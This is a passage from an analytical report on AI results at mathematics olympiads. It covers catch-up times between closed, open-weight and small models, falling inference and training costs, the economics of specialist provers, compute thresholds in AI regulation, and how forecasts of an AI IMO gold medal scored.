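| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

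The scores for the last three models are averages of three runs. In AutoFyn, all three averaged above the gold-medal cutoff of 29, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from bronze to gold. None of them solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, so better software did not make up for everything the weaker models lacked.

The programs differed in running time, tools and access to retrieved information, and the experiment did not separate these effects. Retrieval is a particular concern because solutions were online soon after the contest, and a model that can look them up does not have to solve the problems itself.

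Zhang and colleagues used a longer procedure of solving, reviewing and checking. They supplied Axiom Math's formal versions of the problems, so, as with AlphaProof in 2024, the system did not have to translate them itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each solved all six problems under a rule that gave no partial credit. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

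Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, had each scored 42 in a less formal trial, which received wide press coverage. Axiom Math's model is a specialist prover. GMA Network does not report who graded the proofs. The scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models agree with better-documented tests, so the trial adds little evidence about those two, and it is too weak to establish much about the others.

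### Cheap gold and partial credit

Cline published prices for all eight models it tested on IMO 2026. The last column below counts only problems that earned the full 7 points.

| Model | Reported score | Price of best run | Points from complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 | 28 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 | 21 |
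| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 | 21 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 | 7 |

Six of the eight models reached gold by the reported score, but only two would have on complete solutions alone. Three of the cheaper gold-level results depended on nine points of partial credit from model judges. Myers had noted before the 2025 contest that partial credit on Problems 3 and 6 is usually hard to get. The low prices are therefore better evidence of what it costs to solve three problems than of what it costs to reach gold.

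GLM 5.2 is a useful check on the grading because the two tests agree when partial credit is not an issue. Cline gave it 21 points, all from complete solutions, and it averaged 20.7 under AutoFyn's strict standard when run in its developer's own agent.

Keeping the best of several attempts at each problem, as Cline did, can make a model look much more reliable than it is. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would solve all six in 26% of single runs. If the tester makes three attempts at each problem and keeps the best, the chance of a perfect score rises to 95%. The price in the table would still cover only one run, although the three attempts cost about three times as much.

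Some of the retries were necessary because bugs in Cline's software had unfairly lowered models' scores. Cline hid the models' identities from the graders, gave the models no tool except one for submitting a solution, and checked the records for internet use. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's true price were five times the published one, the contest would cost about $16, compared with roughly $12,000 for the Nemotron system's run.

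### What a gold medal meant each year

A system could earn gold with a weaker performance in one year than in another. In 2025, 46 students scored 35 points, according to the forum thread *Maxproof* (ilreb, 2026). Since 72 students won gold, only 26 scored higher than OpenAI's and Google's models, which also scored 35.

In 2024, 58 students beat the specialists' 28 points, which earned silver. In 2026, up to 54 students beat the Nemotron system's 30 points, which earned gold. By the number of students ahead, NVIDIA's gold is closer to Google DeepMind's 2024 silver than to the 2025 golds, though the Nemotron system, unlike AlphaProof, kept to the students' time limit.

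The students' ranking is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. In Cline's trial, most models solved Problem 5 completely, while the median student scored 2 points on it. Problem 2 was much harder for the cheaper models, and only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 got full marks on it.

A contest of six problems also gives coarse results. Each problem is worth 7 points, equal to the gap between the bronze and silver cutoffs in 2026, so the jury's choice of problems can change which medal the same system earns.

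### Catch-up times

The contest dates show when a system first demonstrated a level, but it may have been capable of reaching that level months earlier. A range can allow for this:

shortest gap = follower's last known failure − leader's first success

longest gap = follower's first success − leader's last known failure

The companies first showed gold in July 2025. In May 2025, one of Noam Brown's colleagues at OpenAI had put the chance of gold at less than one in three, so we can treat that month as the last date without it. In October 2025, GPT-5 and two other public models still failed Problem 6, even with Huang and Yang's loop. Public models got full marks in July 2026. They therefore reached full marks between 3 months (July to October 2025) and 14 months (May 2025 to July 2026) after the companies reached gold.

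The other ranges use the same method. For the specialists, the last date without a silver-level score is the July 2023 contest. If there is no record of the follower failing, the shortest gap is zero.

| Leader | Follower | Time between first results | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' silver, July 2024 | Company gold, July 2025 | 12 months | 10 to 24 months |
| Company gold, July 2025 | Open-weight gold, November 2025 | 4 months | 0 to 6 months |
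| Company gold, July 2025 | Gold from a 30-billion-parameter model, March 2026 | 8 months | 0 to 10 months |
| Company gold, July 2025 | Full marks from a public model, July 2026 | 12 months | 3 to 14 months |

These ranges are approximate. The low odds a colleague gave are only indirect evidence that OpenAI's model wasn't ready, and a few failures don't prove that every model in a class would have failed.

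"General" is also a loose description of the models in the first row, because Google had given its model extra mathematical training and OpenAI's was private. If only publicly available general models count, the date is still July 2025, 12 months after the specialists' silver, because Huang and Yang's loop got five complete solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro that month. That result relied on hints for two problems, but by October they had a version without hints. For a model working without such a loop, the first strong results on a new IMO came in July 2026, 24 months after the silver.

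The followers in the second and third rows are specialists. The open-weight date is for DeepSeekMath-V2, and the small-model date is for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which was trained for several subjects but with a good deal of proof data. SU-01, another model of the same size, reached the same score later in 2026. All three attempted the 2025 problems with no official time limit, and after solutions had been public for months and could have entered their training data. Four and eight months are therefore the most favorable estimates of how fast smaller or open models caught up.

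Open-weight systems did not reach gold under contest conditions until July 2026, when the Nemotron system did so a year after the two companies. Kimi K3 scored highest among the open-weight general models in Cline's trial that month, with 35 points by the generous count and 28 counting only complete solutions.

Small general models have not clearly caught up. Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, which has about as many parameters as SU-01, scored 16 points in Cline's trial, exactly the bronze cutoff, and solved only one problem completely. Specialist training therefore seems to have helped small models more than large ones. The comparison is loose, because SU-01 used a long search to earn its 35 points on the 2025 problems, and Qwen did not use one.

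The last row compares two different levels, 35 and 42 points. Public models that could score 42 could presumably also score 35, possibly earlier. The gap for the 35 points the companies had reached was therefore at most 14 months and may have been much shorter. After 2026, IMO scores can't show much about further gains among the best general models, because 42 is the maximum score.

### The US olympiad

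The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) provides a second set of dates, because it is held in spring and also requires full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports a test of eleven reasoning models on the 2025 problems, with four runs each. Most solved at most one of the six problems, although the leading models could match top students in contests graded only on a numerical answer.

The models may have been stronger than the failure suggested, as Epoch AI's writer argued at the time. In results published in May 2025, Google's Deep Think solved one of the harder problems on that USAMO.

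On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, or about 41 points out of 42. Public models went from solving almost nothing on one year's paper to nearly everything on the next. This fits the IMO record and suggests that some public models were close to full marks before July 2026. The USAMO result isn't independent confirmation, since the two contests have similar problems and the same companies' models took both.

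Grading had also changed. *Proof or Bluff?* reported that a model could not grade proofs reliably even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem. By 2026, models were doing much of the grading in unofficial tests. They had probably improved as judges, but they still overrated some proofs of the hardest problems.

### Contests with a cap on computing

An AI developer can use as many chips as it likes in the IMO, but the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, restricts teams to fixed hardware. Teams submit open-weight models that run without internet access, and each problem has a whole-number answer. The problems are new and stay hidden until the competition ends, which largely removes the risk that a model has seen them in training.

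Specialist models won the first two rounds. Numina, a nonprofit, won in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model it had fine-tuned on mathematics. A team from NVIDIA won the second round in April 2025 by solving 34 of 50 harder problems. Its model had five hours on four L4 chips, or 20 GPU-hours in total. This works out to 24 GPU-minutes per problem, compared with about 800 GPU-hours per problem for NVIDIA's IMO system on much faster chips.

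Without the cap on computing, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a general model, solved 47 of 50 problems from another set in the second round. The specialist's advantage was therefore how much it could do on cheap hardware, and a general model with more computing passed it by the end of the round or soon afterwards. These problems don't require proofs, so the result applies more directly to tests like the AIME than to the IMO.

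## Estimates of how fast the cost falls, and what this means for going first

Contest results give only a few catch-up times, each based on one or two systems. Researchers have also estimated lags and price falls from many models and tests. These estimates depend less on any single result, but most of the tests have short answers and hardly any require a proof.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

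Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day since the start of the year, it took the top open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

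The rule for "clearly better" is lenient towards open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the gap grows to six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) the best score grows by 14 points a year. By this rough check, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which supports the longer figure.

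The gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to new problems, such as those at the next IMO.

Estimates for single subjects fall between these figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity.

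None of these sources gives a lag for mathematics alone. In the contest record, an open-weight model reached gold four months after the leading companies, which matches the general figure. But that model, DeepSeekMath-V2, was specialized for mathematics, and its test problems had been public since July.

### How soon frontier performance runs at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on one gaming graphics card trail the frontier. It allowed up to 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, assuming the user compresses each parameter to about half a byte. It fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

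| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

Of the four lags, the longest is on the only test that people judge. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would make the other three lags look shorter than they are. Olympiad proofs may well be more like the human-judged test, since a grader reads the whole argument.

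Proofs also need more memory than Epoch allowed for. It assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, which take up 6.6 gibibytes on a card with about 30 gibibytes of memory. At the same rate, SU-01's typical first draft of 106,000 tokens would need about 85 gibibytes. Some newer models store far less per token, so a draft that long might still fit, but the 6-to-12-month range doesn't apply directly to proofs.

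The contest results suggest a longer lag for small general models. A year after the first gold medals, Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, which is small enough to meet Epoch's limit, was still far from gold. Specialist models of similar size had already reached that level on older problems.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

In an early estimate, Epoch AI used six benchmarks to calculate how quickly the price per million tokens fell for a model that could reach a given score. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure they would last.

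Price per token is a poor measure of what reasoning models cost to run, because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this and gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, although the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, because the newer model charged more per token. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year across all tasks.

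An academic estimate gives the same range. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) compiled the prices of running whole benchmarks, using data from Epoch and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The price of reaching a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms all contributed.

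The newest estimate is higher, with the cost falling by a factor of 13 each year. It comes from an article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

The price businesses pay per token has fallen more slowly. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). In late summer, frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45%. Because customers were changing what they bought, these figures can't show how the price of a fixed level of performance changed.

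### Does mathematics move faster?

How fast the price falls depends on the test. Thompson cites prices falling by a factor of 24.5 a year for MATH-500 and 3.23 a year for the 2024 AIME. The first is well above the general range of 5 to 10 and the second is below it, although both tests ask for short mathematical answers. MATH-500 is easier, and small models can score well on it. In the FrontierMath example, the price falls by a factor of about five a year, which is at the low end of the range.

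The cost of formal proof has fallen much faster. Running the whole PutnamBench set cost about $6.1 million with AlphaProof and just under $1,000 with Goedel-Architect. If we count two years between the two systems, the price halved about every two months, though the comparison somewhat favors the newer system.

Costs at the IMO itself vary too widely to give a useful estimate of how fast the price falls. At the prices estimated earlier, Huang and Yang's 2025 pipeline would have cost between $12 and $1,060 for six problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in 2026 cost $3.23, so the price fell by a factor of somewhere between 4 and 330.

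General models seem to be relatively strong at mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 on a mathematics index, compared with 166 overall and 164 in software engineering. These scores describe one model at one time, so they are only weak evidence about how fast costs fall. Together, the estimates don't establish that mathematics gets cheaper faster than other tasks.

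### The halving formula

If the cost of a fixed level halves every *h* months, then a level that costs *C* today will cost, after *t* months,

cost = C × 2^(−t/h)

If a hard problem costs $1,000 to solve today and *h* is 4 months, the cost halves three times a year. It falls to $1,000 ÷ 8, or $125, after 12 months and to $1,000 ÷ 64, or about $16, after 24 months.

Most of the published estimates are annual factors. To convert a factor *f* into a halving time, divide 12 by the number of halvings in a year:

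h = 12 ÷ log₂(f)

The table applies the formula to the same $1,000 problem.

| Annual fall | Halving time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23 times (2024 AIME) | 7.1 months | $556 | $310 | $96 |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | $447 | $200 | $40 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | $316 | $100 | $10 |
| 13 times (Epoch, September 2026) | 3.2 months | $277 | $77 | $6 |
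| 24.5 times (MATH-500) | 2.6 months | $202 | $41 | $1.67 |

The slowest and fastest rates give prices that differ by a factor of less than three after six months, and almost 60 after two years. A fall from $1,000 to $1 takes three years if prices fall tenfold each year, but nearly six years at the AIME rate.

The formula assumes that the cost falls at a steady rate, but Epoch AI gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Below some size, a model may be too small to have strong general abilities, however well its developer trains it. Models that learned from a stronger model also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to other work.

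Training costs fall too. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together, these estimates imply that the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls about ninefold each year, halving every 3.8 months.

The choice of software alone can make a large difference to the cost of training. Chung and Du timed the same 100 steps of RL on a 27-billion-parameter model with several programs. On the same H100 chips, the cost ranged from $48 with their own program to $343, about seven times as much, with the most expensive one.

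### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets every developer get more from the same budget (the performance effect). The developers with the largest budgets can therefore reach levels that nobody has reached before. They usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow as the cost falls.

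At Epoch AI's growth rates, both effects can happen at once. Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million on training and a smaller one spends $10 million. A year later, the smaller developer's $10 million buys what would have cost about $90 million before, so it has nearly reached the leader's old level. But leading developers also increase their spending, by about 3.5 times a year according to Epoch AI. The leader now spends $350 million on a run that would have cost about $3.1 billion at the old efficiency, so the gap between the two developers has grown from 10 times to 35.

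This example leaves out imitation. A later developer that can train on a stronger model's outputs can catch up at a lower cost than the formula suggests, which may help explain why open-weight models trail the leading models by months rather than years.

Mathematics fits the argument fairly well. By July 2026, anyone could use AI to get a perfect score on that year's IMO for a few dollars. Two months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If each agent cost between $1 and $10 an hour, which is only a guess, those 880,000 agent-hours cost between $0.9 million and $8.8 million. Few academic groups could pay that for one problem, especially when the run might fail.

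Some results fit this pattern less well. Xiaohongshu, for example, announced its perfect IMO score with the lightest of three related models. Bigger spenders also had models that could score 42, but they may not have entered. The performance effect seems most reliable for problems far beyond the previous frontier. Once several developers are close to a given level, the order in which they reach it may depend on who enters which contest and when.

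### When a lead pays for itself

A developer that is thinking of specialising can compare the value of being ahead with the extra cost. Specialising pays if

value of the lead per month × length of the lead in months > added cost

The added cost excludes anything the developer would have paid for anyway, such as a general model it already needs. The table compares AlphaProof, an early and expensive project, with the Qwen3.8-27B model that Chung and Du trained for 100 steps, which was later and cheap. We assume that the later run took one week of an engineer's time at $300,000 a year, and that a general model would match the result in four months, Epoch's average lag for open-weight models.

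| | AlphaProof | Qwen3.8-27B with added RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $11.7 million | $24 |
| Staff (estimated) | $14.6 million | $5,800 |
| Lead | 12 months | 4 months (assumed) |
| Value per month needed to break even | $2.2 million | about $1,450 |

AlphaProof's lead could have lasted anywhere from 10 to 24 months, so its break-even value is between $1.1 million and $2.6 million a month. Google DeepMind didn't sell the system as a product, so any return would have had to come from research, reputation or use inside the company. We don't know what those were worth.

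The later project has to produce so little value that almost any use would justify it, as long as it creates a lead. Chung and Du's $4.71 model created no lead because Qwen3.8-27B already scored higher before they trained it, so the improvement in score was not worth even that small cost.

A developer can also save money by waiting. If training gets nine times cheaper each year, it gets about 17% cheaper each month, and the first month of delay would save about $2 million of AlphaProof's $11.7 million chip bill. For an expensive project, going first makes sense only if a month's lead is worth more than the month's saving. Delaying a $24 run by a month would save only $4, so there is no financial reason to wait.

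The model treats each month of the lead as equally valuable, which probably overstates what the leader gains. A customer may pay a high price while only one company can do something, and much less once a rival is close. Epoch AI similarly argues in its review of 2025 that a short lag makes it hard to keep a market advantage at any fixed capability.

### Whether specialising still pays

The main argument against specialising is that general models soon make the same gains through ordinary training, as the IMO results suggest. The developer of a specialist model also has to pay for the added training again when a better base model appears, while users of general models get the improvement with the next release.

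Supporters of specialist systems can point out that these systems write proofs a computer can check. Hubert and colleagues argue that natural-language reasoning is still hard to verify rigorously, which limits its use when there is no known solution to compare it with. This is a strong reason to use Lean for research mathematics, but a weaker reason to train a specialist, because general models can now write Lean proofs too, and the checker gives the same guarantee whichever model wrote the proof.

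Lower running costs are a better argument for training a specialist model, since training can make each later problem cheaper to solve, as it did for AlphaProof. To include this, the break-even rule needs another term on the left side, the saving per problem multiplied by the number of problems. If a small specialist model saves a tenth of a cent per problem compared with a general model of equal accuracy, it needs about 5.8 million problems to recover $5,800. A company that checks homework for millions of students might have that many, but a team preparing for one olympiad would not.

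How much a developer should spend to make answers cheap also depends on how RL improves a model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so each use remains expensive. He bases this partly on OpenAI's published AIME results for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%.

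Epoch AI replies that Ord infers too much from a chart with few points and no numbers on its compute axis. It adds that later RL methods have improved faster with compute, at least in smaller experiments, and that the price of reaching any given level of performance soon falls. Its example is a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Ord's argument matters most to whoever goes first, because they pay the price before it falls.

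Specialist work can also improve general models, as with the proof examples in the general Nemotron model's training data. If the company reuses data and methods that account for half of a project's cost, only the other half has to earn a return from mathematics. AlphaProof's break-even value would then fall to about $1.1 million a month.

On this evidence, training a specialised model only to raise its contest score no longer looks like a good investment, because the best general models already get the maximum score. Specialising can still be worthwhile for a small model with many users, or for a developer that expects to reuse what it learns.

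### What follows for rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute as a sign of how capable a model is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, which makes such thresholds practical, but a fixed number matches a changing level of ability. Epoch AI's estimates for four models show this:

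| Model | Released | Training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 despite being below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. Kimi K2.5 also comes within 2 points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the compute, though Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

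Mathematical specialists can also stay under the threshold. AlphaProof's main RL run would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations even if every chip had worked constantly at its rated peak of 918 trillion operations a second. For NVIDIA's contest system, the six-operations rule of thumb gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining the base model. Fine-tuning it on proofs added roughly 1.3 × 10²², or 0.2%. A rule based only on the size of the added training would miss this kind of specialisation almost entirely.

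Training compute also leaves out the compute a developer uses on each problem. OpenAI's 88-hour run would not count towards a training threshold, however many agents took part. AlphaProof's test-time RL is harder to classify, because it adjusts the model's parameters for one problem at a time. A regulator would have to decide whether it counts as training or use. Across Google DeepMind's tests on past IMO problems, test-time RL used more compute in total than the main RL run.

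No single threshold can follow both of the effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe. It would have to fall about sixfold each year to keep covering models with a particular level of ability, based on Epoch's estimate of training efficiency, but rise about fivefold each year to keep covering only the largest runs, since frontier training compute has grown at that rate since 2020. Two thresholds that both started at 10²⁵ and changed at these rates would be 30 times apart after one year and 900 times apart after two.

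The rising version is better suited to finding new abilities early, because they are most likely to appear in the largest runs. The falling version would soon cover so many small developers that it would be hard to enforce. A regulator could therefore use a high threshold to decide which models to test first, and then base any lasting restrictions on the test results. Based on the published lags, the regulator would probably have roughly four to ten months between the first closed model with a new ability and an open-weight model that matches it.

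## Forecasts of olympiad performance and how they fared

To prepare before a closed model shows a new ability, a regulator needs a forecast of when it will. Olympiad mathematics is a useful test of such forecasts because people have published probabilities for an AI gold medal since 2021. According to most of the early forecasts, a gold by 2025 was unlikely.

### Forecasts made before the 2025 results

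In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, compared estimates of the chance that an AI could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Under the terms Christiano set out the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI had to be built before the contest and work within the students' time limit. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

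The forecasters bet their reputations, not money. Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, where "transformative" means having effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He was less impressed by a bronze or silver, and guessed that an AI had a 20% chance of winning one.

The lowest estimates came from a tournament that ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts worked in teams and wrote out their reasons (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold by July 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. The AI experts'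 figure may rest on few people, since only five to nine of them answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, provided Google published a result. It gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems.

Prediction market prices moved a great deal in the months before the result. Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* used the Christiano–Yudkowsky question. One trader bought at 81% in early 2025, during a discussion of OpenAI's o3-mini, while a copy of the page from before the result shows 45%. Prediction markets stood near 20% shortly before OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because the public models had just done poorly on the new problems. The Manifold price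 then jumped to 93%, according to a comment under Christiano's post.

### How the wording decided the outcome

Many of these questions go back to the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for testing AI at the olympiad. Its draft rules require proofs that Lean can check within ten minutes, set the same time limit for the AI as for students, and allow no partial credit. Developers must also release the system as open source before the first day of the contest. In 2025, OpenAI and Google met neither the Lean nor the open-source condition, because their models were private and wrote proofs in prose.

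Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule in 2021 as a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and he forecast only that the technical capability would exist. Christiano later wrote on Manifold that he would accept proofs that were formal or in prose, and would let a company grade its own work if the result looked defensible. But the company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and it couldn't make a hundred attempts and report only the one that won gold. He conceded on these terms, and the market resolved to Yes.

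Other questions about the same contest came out differently:

| Question | Condition that mattered | After the 2025 golds |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's | AI built before the contest, any style of proof | Yes |
| Manifold, on public models | Public access before the contest | No |
| Polymarket, on gold in 2025 | Confirmation by the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | "Yes" shares traded at 0.1 cents |
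| Metaculus, on open-source AI | Open-source system | Still open |

The third row comes from *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a question on the betting site Polymarket with about $1 million in trades. Its final prices imply it settled as No, although two companies had reached gold. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, which funds the AIMO Prize. Traders on both sites had to predict what these bodies would recognise as well as what AI could do.

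The creator of the market in the second row, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved it to No, citing MathArena's low scores for public models. A trader objected, pointing to Huang and Yang's five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The creator replied that people who know the answers can nudge a model towards them, and that this work had used hints. He offered to pay "Yes" bettors double if the same prompts and models reached gold or close to it in 2026, which he considered "extraordinarily unlikely". Huang and Yang's later results without hints suggest that he was too confident.

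Prediction market prices also varied with small differences in wording. A copy of Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* from before the contest shows three probabilities for nearly the same event: 77% for a first gold "or equivalent" in 2025, 58% for gold on any IMO by the end of 2025, and 45% for gold at IMO 2025 itself. Some of the spread is probably noise, because the first market had only 14 traders.

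Christiano's 4% forecast depended on which problem counted as the hardest. In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which almost no students solved. But under his rule, Problem 3 counted as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as was the case that year, and AlphaProof failed Problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the time limit. In 2025 the hardest problem was Problem 6, and both companies' models failed it.

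Epoch AI's writer gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6 or show real creativity. Both companies' models solved Problem 3, so what he had thought unlikely happened. However, Epoch AI's later review found that Problem 3 was only of medium difficulty that year and that the obvious approach worked. It found no sign of the creativity the forecast was meant to capture.

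### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Yudkowsky's 16% scores (0.16 − 1)², or 0.706. The table uses his figure and Christiano's as exact probabilities, though both gave them as limits.

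| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, gold | 2.3% | Yes | 0.955 |
| Christiano, gold | 8% | Yes | 0.846 |
| Yudkowsky, gold | 16% | Yes | 0.706 |
| Christiano, hardest problem | 4% | No | 0.002 |

All three forecasts of gold scored worse than a 50% forecast would have. This is weak evidence about the forecasters, because events with an 8% chance happen about once in twelve tries. If the true chance of gold was 16%, someone who always said 16% would average a score of 0.134, and someone who always said 8% would average 0.141. The better forecaster's advantage is 0.006 per question, far less than the amount either score changes when a single question resolves Yes instead of No.

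Christiano measured the bet in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favour. Yudkowsky earned one bit because he had given the gold twice the probability Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two equally would now trust Yudkowsky 67% and Christiano 33%. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One commenter thought that doubling the odds was far too large an update, given how little time either had spent on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

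If Yudkowsky's probabilities were right, he would gain about 0.05 bits per question on average, because most such questions end in No. We would need about 4.2 bits, or roughly 85 independent questions of this kind, to be 95% sure he was the better forecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, but both groups underestimated AI progress. For the IMO and three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. However, four results from one fast-moving field are hardly independent. *2025 in AI predictions* finds the opposite error in a collection of forecasts about 2025, most of which expected too much of AI, though people who publish bold predictions may be unusually optimistic.

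### Which kind of system they expected

Most of the forecasters who gave reasons expected a specialist system to win the first gold. In his note on Manifold, Christiano wrote that his main worry had been that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when the cutoff was 28 points or less. Such a system might solve the two easiest problems, along with geometry, inequalities in three variables and some routine kinds of equation. He estimated this would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. He thought it "very unlikely that an LLM could do hard ad hoc combinatorics problems".

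This describes the specialists' near miss in 2024 well, when they solved no combinatorics problems. Christiano also admitted an earlier mistake that had little to do with AI. He first considered gold by 2025 out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs.

A commenter on the original bet, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest with harder problems than the IMO, thought 8% was too low for the same reason. The commenter argued that a program built for routine algebra and geometry might have scored 35 at the 2015 IMO while being nowhere near able to solve Problem 6. Ten years later the winning AI score was 35, with Problem 6 unsolved, but it came from language models rather than a program of that kind.

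Expectations had changed little by 2025. One Manifold trader wrote that the winner "won't be just an LLM" and noted that AlphaProof was already very close. Epoch AI's writer said that "LLMs in particular struggle with proofs" because their RL training had mostly used problems with short answers. A few people disagreed. After OpenAI described its o1 model in 2024, another trader concluded that "you don't even need specific math fine-tuning", only more computing time for each problem.

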